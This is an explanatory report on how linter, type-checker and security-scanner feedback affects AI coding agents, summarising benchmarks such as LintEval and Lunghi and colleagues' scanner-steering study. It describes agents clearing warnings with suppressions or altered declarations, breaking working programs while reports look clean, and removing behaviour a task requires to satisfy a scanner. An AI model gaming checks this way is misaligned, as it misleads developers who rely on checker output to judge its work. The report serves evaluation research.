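# When linter and type-checker feedback makes AI coding agents worse

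## What do static checkers tell a coding agent, and when has their feedback made things worse?

A static checker examines source code without running it. Linters check code against rules on style, likely bugs and bad practice. Type checkers test whether a program uses values consistently with their types, which catches errors such as a number used where text belongs. Security scanners look for patterns linked to vulnerabilities. Compilers have done similar analysis since the early 1960s, and most code editors now underline suspect lines as the programmer writes.

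A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs tools in a loop until it judges a task done. Developers often connect static checkers to that loop so that the agent gets a list of problems in its code and can fix them. This often works, but an agent can also clear the whole list with edits that stop the program from doing its job, and the empty list won't show that the program is broken.

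### Three messages about one function

This Python function should draw the winner of a raffle from a list of names:

```
1  import random
2
3  def pick_winner(names: list[str]) -> str:
4      count = len(names)
5      winner = random.randrange(len(names))
6      return winner
```

Line 3 declares that the function takes a list of strings and returns a string. Line 5 picks a random position in the list. Line 6 has a bug because it returns that position instead of the name at that position. Nothing uses the value from line 4.

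Three common Python tools each flag one line. Ruff, a linter from Astral, flags line 4 under the rule *unused-variable (F841)*. The security scanner Bandit flags line 5, which matches an entry in *blacklist_calls*, its list of suspect function calls. The type checker mypy flags line 6 under one of the rules in its *Error codes enabled by default*.

| | Linter (Ruff) | Type checker (mypy) | Security scanner (Bandit) |
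|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | F841 | return-value | B311 |
| Location | line 4 | line 6 | line 5 |
| Severity | none listed | error | low |
| Text | Local variable `count` is assigned to but never used | Incompatible return value type (got "int", expected "str") | Standard pseudo-random generators are not suitable for security/cryptographic purposes |

Each column is one warning, which here includes what some tools call errors or alerts. The rule is an identifier that a developer can look up or switch off. The location is where the tool found a mismatch, though the mistake may be elsewhere. For example, mypy points to line 6, but the fault could just as well be a wrong declaration on line 3. Severity is a general rating of the rule that ignores the program being checked, and it mostly serves as a filter. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues,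 2026) counts only Bandit warnings of medium severity or higher, which would exclude the one about line 5. The text is a template with a few names filled in.

Many agents receive warnings through a language server, a background program that also supplies agents and editors with symbol information. docs.rs' *Struct lsp_types::Diagnostic* lists the fields in the record the server sends for each warning. Only the range of text and the message are required; the rule, the severity and the name of the tool are optional. The record has no field for what the code being checked should do.

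That gap matters for all three warnings. Mypy's warning identifies a real bug, which `return names[winner]` fixes. But changing the declaration to `-> int` also clears the warning, and so does `return str(winner)`, which makes the function return "3" instead of the winner's name. Ruff's warning is correct, and deleting line 4 doesn't change what the program does. Whether Bandit's warning matters depends on the raffle. A predictable generator is a real weakness in a lottery with prize money, but if the prize is a box of chocolates at the office, the warning is a false alarm, meaning that it flags code that is correct for its purpose. And if the organisers want to repeat the draw from a published seed, the recommended replacement, Python's `secrets` module, would break the program because it doesn't accept a seed.

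### Why checkers miss faults and raise false alarms

The raffle function also crashes when the list is empty, a fault that none of the three warnings covers. Better engineering cannot remove every such miss without adding false alarms. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, explain why using Rice's theorem of 1953. Informally, the theorem states that all interesting questions about the input and output of programs are undecidable, which means that no analyser can answer any of them correctly for every program.

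They suppose that an analyser could always decide whether a variable keeps one constant value. They give it a program that sets x to 17, simulates some other program, and sets x to 18 if that simulation ever finishes. Here x stays at 17 exactly when the simulated program runs forever, so the analyser could decide whether any given program halts. Turing proved in 1937 that this is impossible.

Static checkers can therefore only approximate, and their builders choose which way they err. A verification tool is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it covers, though it may raise spurious warnings. Møller and Schwartzbach note that nobody will use a bug finder that reports many false positives, so analysers for real languages often sacrifice some soundness to gain precision and speed. Under the theorem, a tool could make only one kind of mistake (a tool that flags every line misses nothing),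 but practical tools both miss errors and raise false warnings.

Many false alarms occur simply because the scanner never receives the task. Bandit's rule B311 matches calls to any of nine functions in Python's `random` module, whatever the program does with the numbers. Astral's *suspicious-non-cryptographic-random-usage (S311)*, which describes Ruff's version of the same rule, limits its advice to random numbers used for security, yet its example of flagged code is a bare call with no stated purpose. Even a perfect analysis of the code would not show whether the task needs the flagged behaviour. Scanners also miss real problems for the same reason. Lunghi and colleagues point out that pattern rules cannot detect flaws in business logic, missing authorisation checks or vulnerabilities that depend on what happens at run time.

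Type checkers have better evidence of what the programmer intended, since the annotations record part of it. But they can still flag correct code. According to the mypy documentation, its check on metaclasses, an advanced Python feature, may produce false positives, and another rule flags a pattern that is usually, but not always, a programming error.

### Optional types and the ways around them

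Python runs the raffle function whether or not its annotations are true. PEP 484, Python's typing proposal, states that the language will remain dynamically typed and that type hints are never meant to become mandatory. Typing is gradual, so a team can annotate as much of its code as it likes. Under PEP 484, a checker should give an unannotated function the most general type possible or ignore it. TypeScript similarly adds optional types to JavaScript, and its compiler removes them before the program runs.

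A system like this needs a way to describe values the checker has no information about. Python uses the type `Any`. Mypy's *Common issues and solutions* page explains that the checker permits arbitrary operations on such a value, and recommends `Any` where no more precise type exists. `Any` is an escape hatch, a type construct that switches off checking for a value. Casts serve a similar purpose, as do TypeScript's `any` and its non-null assertion, an exclamation mark the programmer adds to assert that a value is present. A suppression is a blunter tool, a comment or setting that makes the checker ignore a warning, such as `# type: ignore` at the end of a line.

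Programmers need both to overrule false alarms, but they are also the easiest edit for an agent told to clear all warnings. Adding `# type: ignore` to line 6 of the raffle function silences mypy, and the function still returns a number. The code is now checker-clean, meaning that the static checker reports nothing about it. When code imports a name that does not exist, mypy reports the error and then treats the name as `Any`, so whoever silences that one message also loses the checks on every later use of the name.

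### How a warning reaches the model

A language model produces each action from its context: the task, the files it has opened, its own earlier edits and the output of its tools, all as one growing text. A checker can influence the agent only by adding to that text. One turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The model outputs an edit, for instance a new version of line 6.
2. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, writes the change to the file.
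3. The harness runs a checker on the result.
4. The harness attaches any warnings to its reply, and they enter the context.
5. The model produces its next action from the longer context. This may be another edit, a test run or a final answer, which ends the loop.

The details vary by product, and Nous Research's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)* documents them for the agent Hermes. After each write, Hermes checks the syntax, which takes microseconds, and uses a language server only if the syntax is clean. It then shows the model only the warnings that the file did not have before the edit. Hermes waits for the language server only while the whole operation stays under about 80 milliseconds. Later results are included in the reply to the agent's next action, under a label that names the earlier edit. Hermes never rewrites earlier messages, so a warning stays in the context even after the agent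 has fixed the line.

In this loop, a checker can run on each edit, when the agent runs mypy or Ruff in a terminal, or at the end. Hermes checks on each edit. If the model produces its final answer while a check is still running, Hermes waits up to five seconds and sends the model any problems before accepting the answer. Lunghi and colleagues also built a version that checks earlier, after every completed line of new code, and rolls the text back when a warning appears.

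A warning's usefulness depends on when the check runs. Checking after each edit catches mistakes early, but it also flags unfinished work. For example, an agent that writes a call to a helper function before writing the helper gets a missing-name error, which is correct at that moment but useless. Checking at the end avoids this, but by then the agent may have written more code that depends on a real mistake.

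### What "worse" means

Functional correctness is whether a program does what the task asks, and researchers usually measure it with tests. The standard score is Pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single attempt passes all tests. *LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which models revise existing files in response to linter warnings. Its correctness score is the share of revised files that still pass the tests the originals passed.

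Checker feedback makes things worse when the same model, on the same tasks, has a lower Pass@1 with the feedback than without it. When the feedback is meant to improve security, the corresponding score is the share of programs that are both functional and secure, because a server that no longer starts is hard to attack but useless. Using more computation to reach the same score wastes money, but that is a separate problem. A thin test suite lets broken programs through and makes the feedback look harmless, which is why Deng and colleagues chose programming-contest problems with 50 to 200 test cases each.

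Each program makes one of four transitions from its state before the feedback to its state after. The table below gives invented figures for 100 programs that a model revises once with a linter's warnings in its context.

| Before → after | Programs | Warnings before | Warnings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass → pass | 56 | 280 | 50 |
| Pass → fail (regression) | 14 | 90 | 10 |
| Fail → pass (repair) | 6 | 30 | 10 |
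| Fail → fail | 24 | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Warnings fall by 80%, but pass@1 also falls, from 70% to 62%. The net change in passing programs is repairs minus regressions, here 6 − 14 = −8. Programs that pass both times or fail both times don't affect it.

Excluding broken programs from the warning count still hides the damage. Among the 62 programs that pass at the end, warnings fall by 81%, from 310 to 60. Deng and colleagues score warnings only on passing programs so that a model gets no credit for warnings it removed by breaking the code, but such a score needs to be reported alongside Pass@1.

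In the invented example the revision repairs 6 of 30 failing programs and breaks 14 of 70 working ones. Both rates are 20%, and the result is still a loss, because more programs started out working. In general, let p be the share of programs that pass at the start, r the share of failing programs that the revision repairs, and g the share of working programs that it breaks. Then

change in Pass@1 = (1 − p) × r − p × g

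and the revision helps only if r/g is greater than p/(1 − p). When 70% of programs already work, the repair rate has to be more than 2.3 times the regression rate. At 90% it has to be more than nine times. Feedback that helps a weak model can thus hurt a strong one even if both handle the warnings equally well.

The programs an experiment starts with also limit what it can find. Every program in *LintEval* passes its tests at the outset, so there are no failures to repair, and Pass@1 can only stay level or fall. This design measures regressions cleanly, but it cannot measure the net effect on a mixture of passing and failing code. A benchmark made up only of failing programs can measure repairs but not regressions.

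### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing a model's first draft with its revision after feedback doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings, because rewriting can itself change whether the code works. Even without warnings, a model that rewrites its code may break a working program or notice a bug.

A fair test therefore needs an unguided baseline, in which the same model does the same tasks and stops where it normally would, and a control that iterates without the checker. Lunghi and colleagues use Self-Refine as the control, a method in which the model criticises and revises its own program, with the same five-round limit as the other methods. Deng and colleagues keep the instruction to improve the file but remove the list of warnings from the prompt. The difference between the baseline and the control is the effect of revising, and the difference between the control and the guided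 run is the effect of the warnings. Deng and colleagues also score an unedited copy of each file. Because the original programs all work, these copies pass every test, and no revision can score higher.

Chance can also affect the results. Models behind a commercial interface can give different answers to the same prompt even at settings that should remove randomness, so Lunghi and colleagues run each of those experiments three times. They compare outcomes task by task with McNemar's test, which uses only the programs whose outcome changed and measures how unlikely the split would be if repairs and regressions were equally likely. With 14 regressions and 6 repairs, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time by chance. An eight-point drop on 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence, while the same proportions on 1,000 tasks would leave little doubt.

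The grader also has to be independent of the checker. If the same scanner supplies the warnings and grades the result, an agent can score well by removing whatever the scanner matches while leaving the weakness in place. Lunghi and colleagues grade security with tests, attacks on the running program or a separate language model, depending on the benchmark.

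## How often does fixing linter warnings break working code?

Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 working programs from their benchmark, *LintEval*, along with a linter's warnings about each one. The model cleared most of the warnings but broke about a third of the programs. Other experiments with linter feedback found smaller losses, and one found a gain, but those experiments started from different code and ran tests between revisions.

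### The task and the scores

The benchmark contains 13,061 solutions to programming-contest problems, with 6,165 in C++, 4,221 in Python and 2,675 in Java. One linter per language (clang-tidy, Pylint and PMD) produced 171,662 warnings, or about 13 for an average program of 61 lines. Two thirds of the warnings concern style, such as variable names. Most of the rest concern likely bugs, slow code and awkward structure.

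The model gets one program, the full list of warnings about it, and instructions to fix as many as possible while preserving the program's behaviour, introducing no new warnings and keeping edits small. It answers once, with a complete new file, and can't run the linter or the tests first.

Since every program passes its tests at the start, 100% minus Pass@1 is the regression rate. The second score, Reduction@P, is the net share of warnings removed:

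Reduction@P = (warnings fixed − warnings introduced) / original warnings

All three counts cover only the programs that still pass. A warning counts as fixed if no warning with the same rule and text remains in the new file. The comparison ignores line numbers because edits can change them. A model that introduces more warnings than it fixes gets a negative score.

The table gives results for a selection of models. In Qwen and Llama model names, a number such as 7B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

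| | Pass@1 | Reduction@P |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | 100% | 0% |
| Rule-based fixers (no language model) | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.7% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 57.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 53.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 48.8% | −1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 0.5% |
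| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 70.7% |

The published scores appear to be based on only 498 of the 13,061 programs (244 in C++, 203 in Python and 51 in Java). For example, every Java score is a multiple of 1/51. With samples of this size, the sampling error would be about four points either way for the overall scores and about 12 for Java.

The rule-based fixers (Ruff for Python, clang-tidy for C++ and a code formatter for Java) apply predefined edits. They broke nearly a quarter of the programs, which is surprising because developers expect such tools to preserve a program's behaviour. Deng and colleagues don't explain these failures. Some of the breakage may therefore come from the standard fixes, or from how the tools and tests interact, rather than from the models' judgement.

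Deng and colleagues describe a trade-off between removing warnings and keeping programs working. It is much clearer when one model does the same task with and without the warnings than when different models are compared. Among five newer Qwen models, Qwen3-8B removed the most warnings (70.7%) and had the lowest Pass@1, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B removed fewer and had the highest Pass@1. But Qwen3-8B's figure covers only the third of its programs that survived. Across the whole table, models that score higher on one measure don't tend to score lower on the other. The two GPT models lead the other models on both, and Llama-3.2-1B is near the bottom on both.

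### How much of the damage comes from the warnings

As a control, Deng and colleagues had four models do the same task without the list of warnings. The share of working code that broke in the control is the effect of revising alone, and any further breakage with the list is due to the warnings.

| Model | Pass@1 without warnings | Pass@1 with warnings | Loss from revising | Loss from the warnings |
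|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95.4% | 68.3% | 4.6 points | 27.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.5% | 53.0% | 35.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 60.0% | 48.8% | 40.0 points | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.5% | 57.6% | 37.5 points | 4.9 points |

All four models broke more programs when given the list of warnings, though DeepSeek's 4.9-point increase is small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4-mini rarely broke programs without the list, but broke more than a quarter of them with it. The other three broke over a third even without the list, so the warnings account for only a minority of their failures.

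More rewriting doesn't seem to explain the result for GPT-5.4-mini. Among programs that still passed, it added or deleted 69 lines per program without the list and 60 with it. The list changed what the model edited. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini introduced almost half as many new warnings as there were originally, and it reduced the net number of warnings by 45.4%, compared with 90.4% with the list.

GPT-5.2 cleared 87.8% of the warnings in the programs that still worked after its edits and 86.8% in the ones it broke, so a developer who saw only the linter's report couldn't tell which programs were broken. Weaker models were different. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for example, introduced far more warnings than it fixed in the programs it broke.

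Training can improve both scores at once. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned three small Qwen models on code from 1,196 other problems, paired with its warnings and a cleaned-up version from GPT-5.2. The 7B model's Reduction@P rose from 24.7% to 76.0%, and its Pass@1 rose from 53.0% to 61.2%. The smallest model also learned to remove warnings, but its Pass@1 fell from 48.8% to 37.8%. The 7B model preserved more programs (68.3%) but removed fewer warnings (15.8%) when it was instead trained to write solutions from the problem statement.

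### How the broken programs fail

Most broken programs still run, but print a wrong answer. The table divides each model's failures by type.

| Model | Doesn't build | Runtime error | Timeout | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 28.1% | 6.2% | 1.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26.3% | 13.2% | 1.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 40.8% | 9.7% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

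The samples are small (GPT-5.4-mini's row is consistent with just 57 failures), but the share of wrong answers is large in every row. Compiling the revised program, or checking that it starts, would catch only about one in ten of GPT-5.4-mini's failures. Only 16% to 22% of the programs with wrong answers passed at least 90% of their tests, and 2% to 14% passed none. The rest worked on some inputs and failed on many others, so trying one input could easily miss the fault.

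Python was the hardest language for most of the open models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B preserved 67.6% of the C++ programs but only 35.5% of the Python ones, and DeepSeek-v3.2 preserved 68.0% and 46.8%. Deng and colleagues suggest that Python's dynamic typing makes it harder to check that an edit preserves behaviour, and that many Pylint rules cover conventions that the models may not have learned well. The two GPT models did only slightly worse on Python than on C++.

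None of the revisions that Deng and colleagues print breaks a working program, but one shows how much code a model can change in response to a single warning. Pylint reported one unused variable in a 15-line function, and the model rewrote the function as 42 lines. The new code removed that warning and still passed the tests, but it had three new warnings.

Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, print a case where the fix does change the behaviour. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a table of an SQLite database:

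```
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
cursor.execute(query)
```

Bandit warned that building a query from text could let an attacker insert SQL commands. The usual remedy is a placeholder, which keeps the attacker's text separate from the command. GPT-4o applied it:

```
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

SQLite accepts a placeholder for a value but not for a table name, so it rejects this query as a syntax error. When the function catches a database error, it prints a message and returns `None`. It now does this for every table, including those it used to count correctly. The warning is gone, and Blyth and colleagues count it as resolved. Their only criticism of the new version is that GPT-4o wrote the module's description as a comment instead of a docstring. Checking the name against the database's list of tables would have made the original query safe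 without breaking it.

### Repeating the feedback

An agent usually gets more than one attempt, so a later attempt could repair what the first one broke. Deng and colleagues tested this by running mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent, for three rounds in a fixed loop with linter feedback.

| Model | Pass@1, round 1 | Pass@1, round 3 | Reduction@P, round 1 | Reduction@P, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
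| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5% | 65.9% | 77.9% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 67.1% | 63.3% | 71.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.4% | 55.2% | 18.7% | 20.6% |

Reduction@P rose for all three models, but Pass@1 fell by 1.6, 3.8 and 1.2 points, which are net losses of about 8, 19 and 6 of the 498 programs. These losses are much smaller than the losses in round 1, and some could be due to chance. But at least 160 programs per model were already broken after round 1, so even a modest repair rate would have raised Pass@1, and the models instead broke more programs than they repaired. The linter's output didn't mention the failed tests, so a model that had broken a program had no particular reason to look for the fault.

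The gains in Reduction@P call for more caution because, as Deng and colleagues point out, the set of passing programs changes between rounds, so the two percentages describe different sets of programs. Suppose two programs start with ten warnings each, and after round 1 the model has fixed nine in the first and five in the second. Reduction@P is 70%. If the second program breaks in the next round, it drops out of the calculation, and the score rises to 90% even though the model has fixed no more warnings. The published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from programs dropping out.

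### A loop that runs the tests after every fix

Blyth and colleagues report that linter feedback increased correctness. Their experiment differs from *LintEval* in almost every respect. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 470 Python tasks from the PythonSecurityEval benchmark, most of which had tests. GPT-4o first wrote a program for each task. Pylint and Bandit then checked it, and the feedback loop inserted one, two, three, five or all of the warnings into the code at the relevant lines. GPT-4o then returned a new version, and the process could repeat for up to ten rounds.

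After each round, the loop ran the tests again and computed a score. A program that failed any test scored minus infinity, and one that passed them all scored minus the total weight of its warnings. Each Pylint warning had a weight of 3, and each Bandit warning had a weight of 10 to 30, depending on severity. The loop kept the new version only if its score was at least as high as the old one's.

The table shows the share of programs with each class of warning when the model saw all warnings at once.

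| Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint: convention (naming, documentation, layout) | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| Pylint: warning (possible trouble when the program runs) | 54.6% | 10.8% |
| Bandit: security | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| Pylint: error (probable bugs) | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| Pylint: refactor (awkward structure) | 15.4% | 2.9% |

Errors, the class of linter message most closely tied to whether a program works, fell least. GPT-4o was best at tasks such as adding missing documentation and deleting unused imports. When it saw only one warning per round, the least effective setting, almost a third of the programs still had convention warnings after ten rounds.

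The fixes also introduced new problems. Across the experiments, Blyth and colleagues counted 995 new convention warnings, 529 in the warning class, 337 errors, 151 refactoring warnings and 74 security warnings. The new errors included 189 syntax errors, which prevent Python from running the file. About 5% of the revisions added a security problem.

Even so, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 38.2% to 47.8%, and the other settings gave similar gains of about ten points. This is weak evidence about the effect of the warnings, because when a program failed its tests, the loop also put the details of the failure in the next prompt, and GPT-4o may have used those to fix it. Blyth and colleagues didn't run the loop with the test failures alone, which would have separated the two effects. The loop also discarded any revision that broke a passing program, so Pass@1 could only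 rise, unlike in *LintEval*, where it can only fall.

The rule did not protect the 62% of programs that failed at the start. If the old and new versions both failed, the loop kept the one with less severe warnings, whatever else the edit had changed. The row-counting function could lose its one correct query this way if it was already failing a test for another reason.

### How many studies checked

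Studies of tool feedback often don't measure correctness. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the quality of code from language models. Of these, 124 tested tool-feedback loops, in which the model revises code in response to feedback from a linter, compiler, profiler or similar program. Ninety-four of the 124 measured correctness. The other 30 can't show whether the code still worked after the fixes. Only 12 of the 124 looked at any aspect of quality besides the one they set out to improve.

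Kadam counted how correctness changed across every kind of technique in the review, including prompting and training. Among 561 results in which the targeted quality improved, correctness rose in 257, showed no clear change in 51, fell in 27, varied between settings in 65 and wasn't reported in 161. A language model extracted these directions from the papers, and a second person who checked a sample disagreed with about a fifth of them, so the true number of falls could be anywhere from 11 to 44. The count also gives a one-point drop the same weight as a thirty-point drop, and Kadam notes that researchers rarely publish negative results.

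Kadam concludes that tests are the main safeguard when using tool feedback. Most of the loops that accepted a fix without running tests or a similar check either reduced correctness or never measured it. Passing the tool's checks is a weak substitute for testing. In one user study that Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that passed the CodeQL analyser's checks.

### A re-evaluation with newer models

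Kadam also ran a new experiment, using a loop that shows the model up to three warnings per round from Pylint, Bandit and Safety (a scanner for vulnerable packages), with security warnings first. The loop keeps a revision only if the code passes the task's example tests and has fewer warnings than before. Hidden tests then grade the result. Each method could call the model up to four times per task, except the single-draft method, which called it once.

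Two of the other methods are useful controls. One is Self-Refine, which works without a checker. The other is best-of-four, which generates four separate programs, discards those that fail the example tests and picks the one with the least serious warnings. It uses the checkers' output, but the model never sees it or revises anything. These are the Pass@1 scores on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python tasks:

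| Model | Single draft | Self-Refine | Checker loop | Best-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 89.5% | 90.2% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 85.0% | 86.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89.2% | 91.3% | 84.1% | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 81.6% | 84.9% | 84.9% |

The checker loop scored 5 to 10 points below the single draft for three of the four models, even though it ran the example tests before accepting each fix. Those tests are too few to catch every error that the hidden tests catch. But for the two strongest models, Self-Refine, which uses no checker, lowered scores slightly more. Their losses seem to come from revising programs that already worked, as most of DeepSeek's did in *LintEval*. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is the exception, scoring seven points lower with the checker's warnings than with its own criticism.

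To break even, a model with a Pass@1 of 96% needs a repair rate about 25 times its regression rate, compared with about four times at 81%. The only model that gained was gpt-oss-120b, the weakest one here. Kadam gives two possible explanations for the losses. The first drafts scored so high that they left little room for improvement, and HumanEval+ is old enough that its tasks may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate those scores. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, too recent for any of these models to have seen, the checker loop changed Pass@1 by between −0.7 and +2.4 points. The margin of error there was about six points, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

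The test most like an agent's ordinary work used DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks in real codebases. The model worked as an agent and received the checkers' feedback between complete runs. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 75.2% with a single run to 66.2% with the checker loop, a loss larger than the margin of error. Eleven of the 13 models scored lower with the loop, and the average loss across all 13 was 2.5 points. Most of the individual differences were small, and every model did the same tasks, so a few unusual tasks could have affected many models at once. Self-Refine lowered Opus's score almost as much, to 68.5%. Across all 13 models, the checker loop scored about one point lower than Self-Refine on average.

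In the main experiment, the loop reduced maintainability warnings per thousand lines by between 61% and 64% for all four models. But another language model rated the loop's code below the best-of-four code on readability and maintainability for every model.

### The rate depends on the code and the task

A developer can't apply a regression rate from one of these experiments to another codebase. Even within *LintEval*, the rate for a single model varies widely. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was given working code in three tests. It broke 47% of the programs in the main test and 44% in the first round of the agent loop. In the third test, which compared linter warnings with invented developer instructions, it broke only 10% when it saw just the warnings.

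Several features of *LintEval* probably raise its breakage rates. The programs have about one warning for every five lines, far more than a project that has used a linter for years would have. The prompt also asks the model to fix as many warnings as it can, and the model can't test its work. Other features lower the rates. Each contest program fits in a single file, so renaming a function can't break a caller in another file. Many real projects also have fewer tests, so an agent could break more than anyone notices.

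Fixes seem to break programs with many warnings more often than programs with few. After GPT-5.4-mini tried to fix the warnings, 82% of the programs with one warning still worked, as did 75% of those with two to five, 60% of those with six to ten and 64% of those with more than ten. Programs with more warnings are probably longer too, which may account for part of the drop.

The programs with a single warning are the closest to everyday use, where an agent fixes one warning and moves on. Judging by the published percentages, there were 39 such programs, and GPT-5.4-mini broke seven of them. With so few programs, the true breakage rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 33%.

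## What happens when a warning is wrong or contradicts the task?

Most linter warnings in *LintEval* concern style, so a careful model can clear them without changing what the program does. Security warnings often concern the program's behaviour, such as running a command, fetching a web page or accepting outside connections. If the task requires that behaviour, the model can't both do the task and clear the warning. Lunghi and colleagues found that models usually clear the warning and break the program.

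Their November 2026 study compares seven strategies on three sets of Python tasks. It covers Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a newer and much larger model.

### Seven ways to write the same program

Lunghi and colleagues devised two strategies, Steering and Comment, that interrupt the model while it is writing. Steering works like this:

1. The model writes a line of code.
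2. If the code so far is valid Python, the harness runs the scanner Semgrep on it with 225 security rules.
3. When a rule matches, the harness stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
4. The harness adds the warning to the end of the user's message, along with the type of weakness and a recommended fix. GPT-5.2 wrote one recommendation per rule before the experiments began.
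5. The model continues from the cut, with instructions to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

If the same warning comes back in the next round, the harness deletes the whole program so the model can change an earlier decision, such as which package to import. After five rollbacks, or once the process starts repeating, the model finishes the program with the scanner switched off.

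The Comment method does not change the user's message. The model writes a comment before each block of code describing what comes next. When Semgrep reports a problem, the harness cuts the program back to the last of these comments and adds a new one, "I will avoid this issue", followed by Semgrep's message. The harness does not give the model a recommended fix.

Three other strategies revise complete programs. In FDSP, from *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023), the model restates Bandit's report in its own words, proposes several fixes and tries each one until Bandit reports nothing. Lunghi and colleagues also ran FDSP with Semgrep instead of Bandit. *PromSec* (2024) never gives the language model a warning. A neural network alters a graph of the program, and the language model rewrites the code to match the graph. PromSec uses Bandit only to measure progress and end the process.

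The last two strategies, the unguided baseline and the Self-Refine control, don't use a scanner.

### How often the warnings were right

Lunghi and colleagues chose the three benchmarks for how well a scanner's warnings match real weaknesses and the task:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks that target common weaknesses, many of which leave no pattern in the code for a scanner to match.
- BaxBench consists of small web servers. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, wrote tests and attacks for each of them, and Lunghi and colleagues used the 84 Python tasks that fit in one file.
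- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, each chosen because Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution to it. It is the most favourable of the three for a scanner.

The table covers the programs that DeepSeek wrote without guidance and that worked. It combines three runs of each benchmark.

| | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 347 | 166 | 211 |
| Share that is insecure | 62.0% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
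| Share that a scanner flags | 3.5% | 34.3% | 89.6% |
| Insecure share of the flagged programs | 75.0% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Flagged share of the insecure programs | 4.2% | 32.4% | 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus the scanners missed almost every insecure program, so there was little feedback to follow, and no strategy improved significantly on the baseline. On BaxBench a flagged program was slightly less likely to be exploitable than the average program. On RiskyPy the scanners flagged most programs, secure or not, and between 39% and 52% of the flagged programs were secure, depending on the model.

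These false-alarm rates are rough. If a program is insecure for a reason unrelated to the warning, a false warning doesn't count as a false alarm. On RiskyPy, the security verdicts also come from a language model, GPT-5.1. Lunghi and colleagues had two experts check 50 programs by hand. One rated 30 secure and the other only 17, and they agreed on 33. GPT-5.1's verdicts matched each expert's on about 73% of the programs, so they were at least as consistent with the experts' ratings as those ratings were with each other. A stricter judge would still find fewer false alarms.

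### The server that nobody could reach

The prompt for BaxBench requires the program to start a web server on the address 0.0.0.0, which makes the server accept connections through every network interface of its machine. Vero and colleagues run each server in an isolated container and test it from outside, so it has to accept connections from outside the container.

Semgrep has a rule against this setting, *avoid_app_run_with_bad_host*. Its message warns that running an application built with Flask, a Python web framework, on this host "could expose the server publicly". The warning is accurate, but the task requires the exposure. Models typically responded by switching to the loopback address, which accepts connections only from the same machine:

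```
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)      # required by the task
app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)    # clears the warning
```

The second version runs without an error, but no request from outside the container can reach it. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance, meaning the model follows a warning even though the task requires the flagged behaviour. Under Steering, the rule interrupted the models in 83 cases where the baseline program worked. They removed the required setting in 79 of those cases, despite the instruction to put the task first. Two of the three models removed it every time.

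These are DeepSeek's results on BaxBench:

| Strategy | Working | Successfully attacked | Working and secure | Flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.9% | 32.1% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| Comment | 68.3% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 35.3% |
| Self-Refine | 65.1% | 31.3% | 37.7% | 33.3% |
| PromSec | 61.9% | 29.5% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| Steering | 48.0% | 22.2% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 44.0% | 22.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
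| FDSP with Bandit | 2.4% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Steering cut successful attacks by almost a third, but mainly because the attacks could no longer reach the servers. No attacks succeeded against the programs produced by FDSP with Bandit, but almost none of those programs worked.

The two versions of FDSP probably differ so much because the two scanners' rules differ in scope. The 84 tasks consist of 28 applications, each in three web frameworks, and Semgrep's rule covers only Flask. FDSP with Semgrep left 44.0% of the programs working, close to the share of baseline programs that worked and drew no warning (43.3%). It therefore seems to have broken nearly every working program that Semgrep flagged. Bandit's *B104* matches the text "0.0.0.0" anywhere in the code, so it applies to all three frameworks. But in the published results, Bandit flagged under 1% of DeepSeek's baseline programs, though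 this rule should match nearly all of them. The scan behind those figures may have left the rule out.

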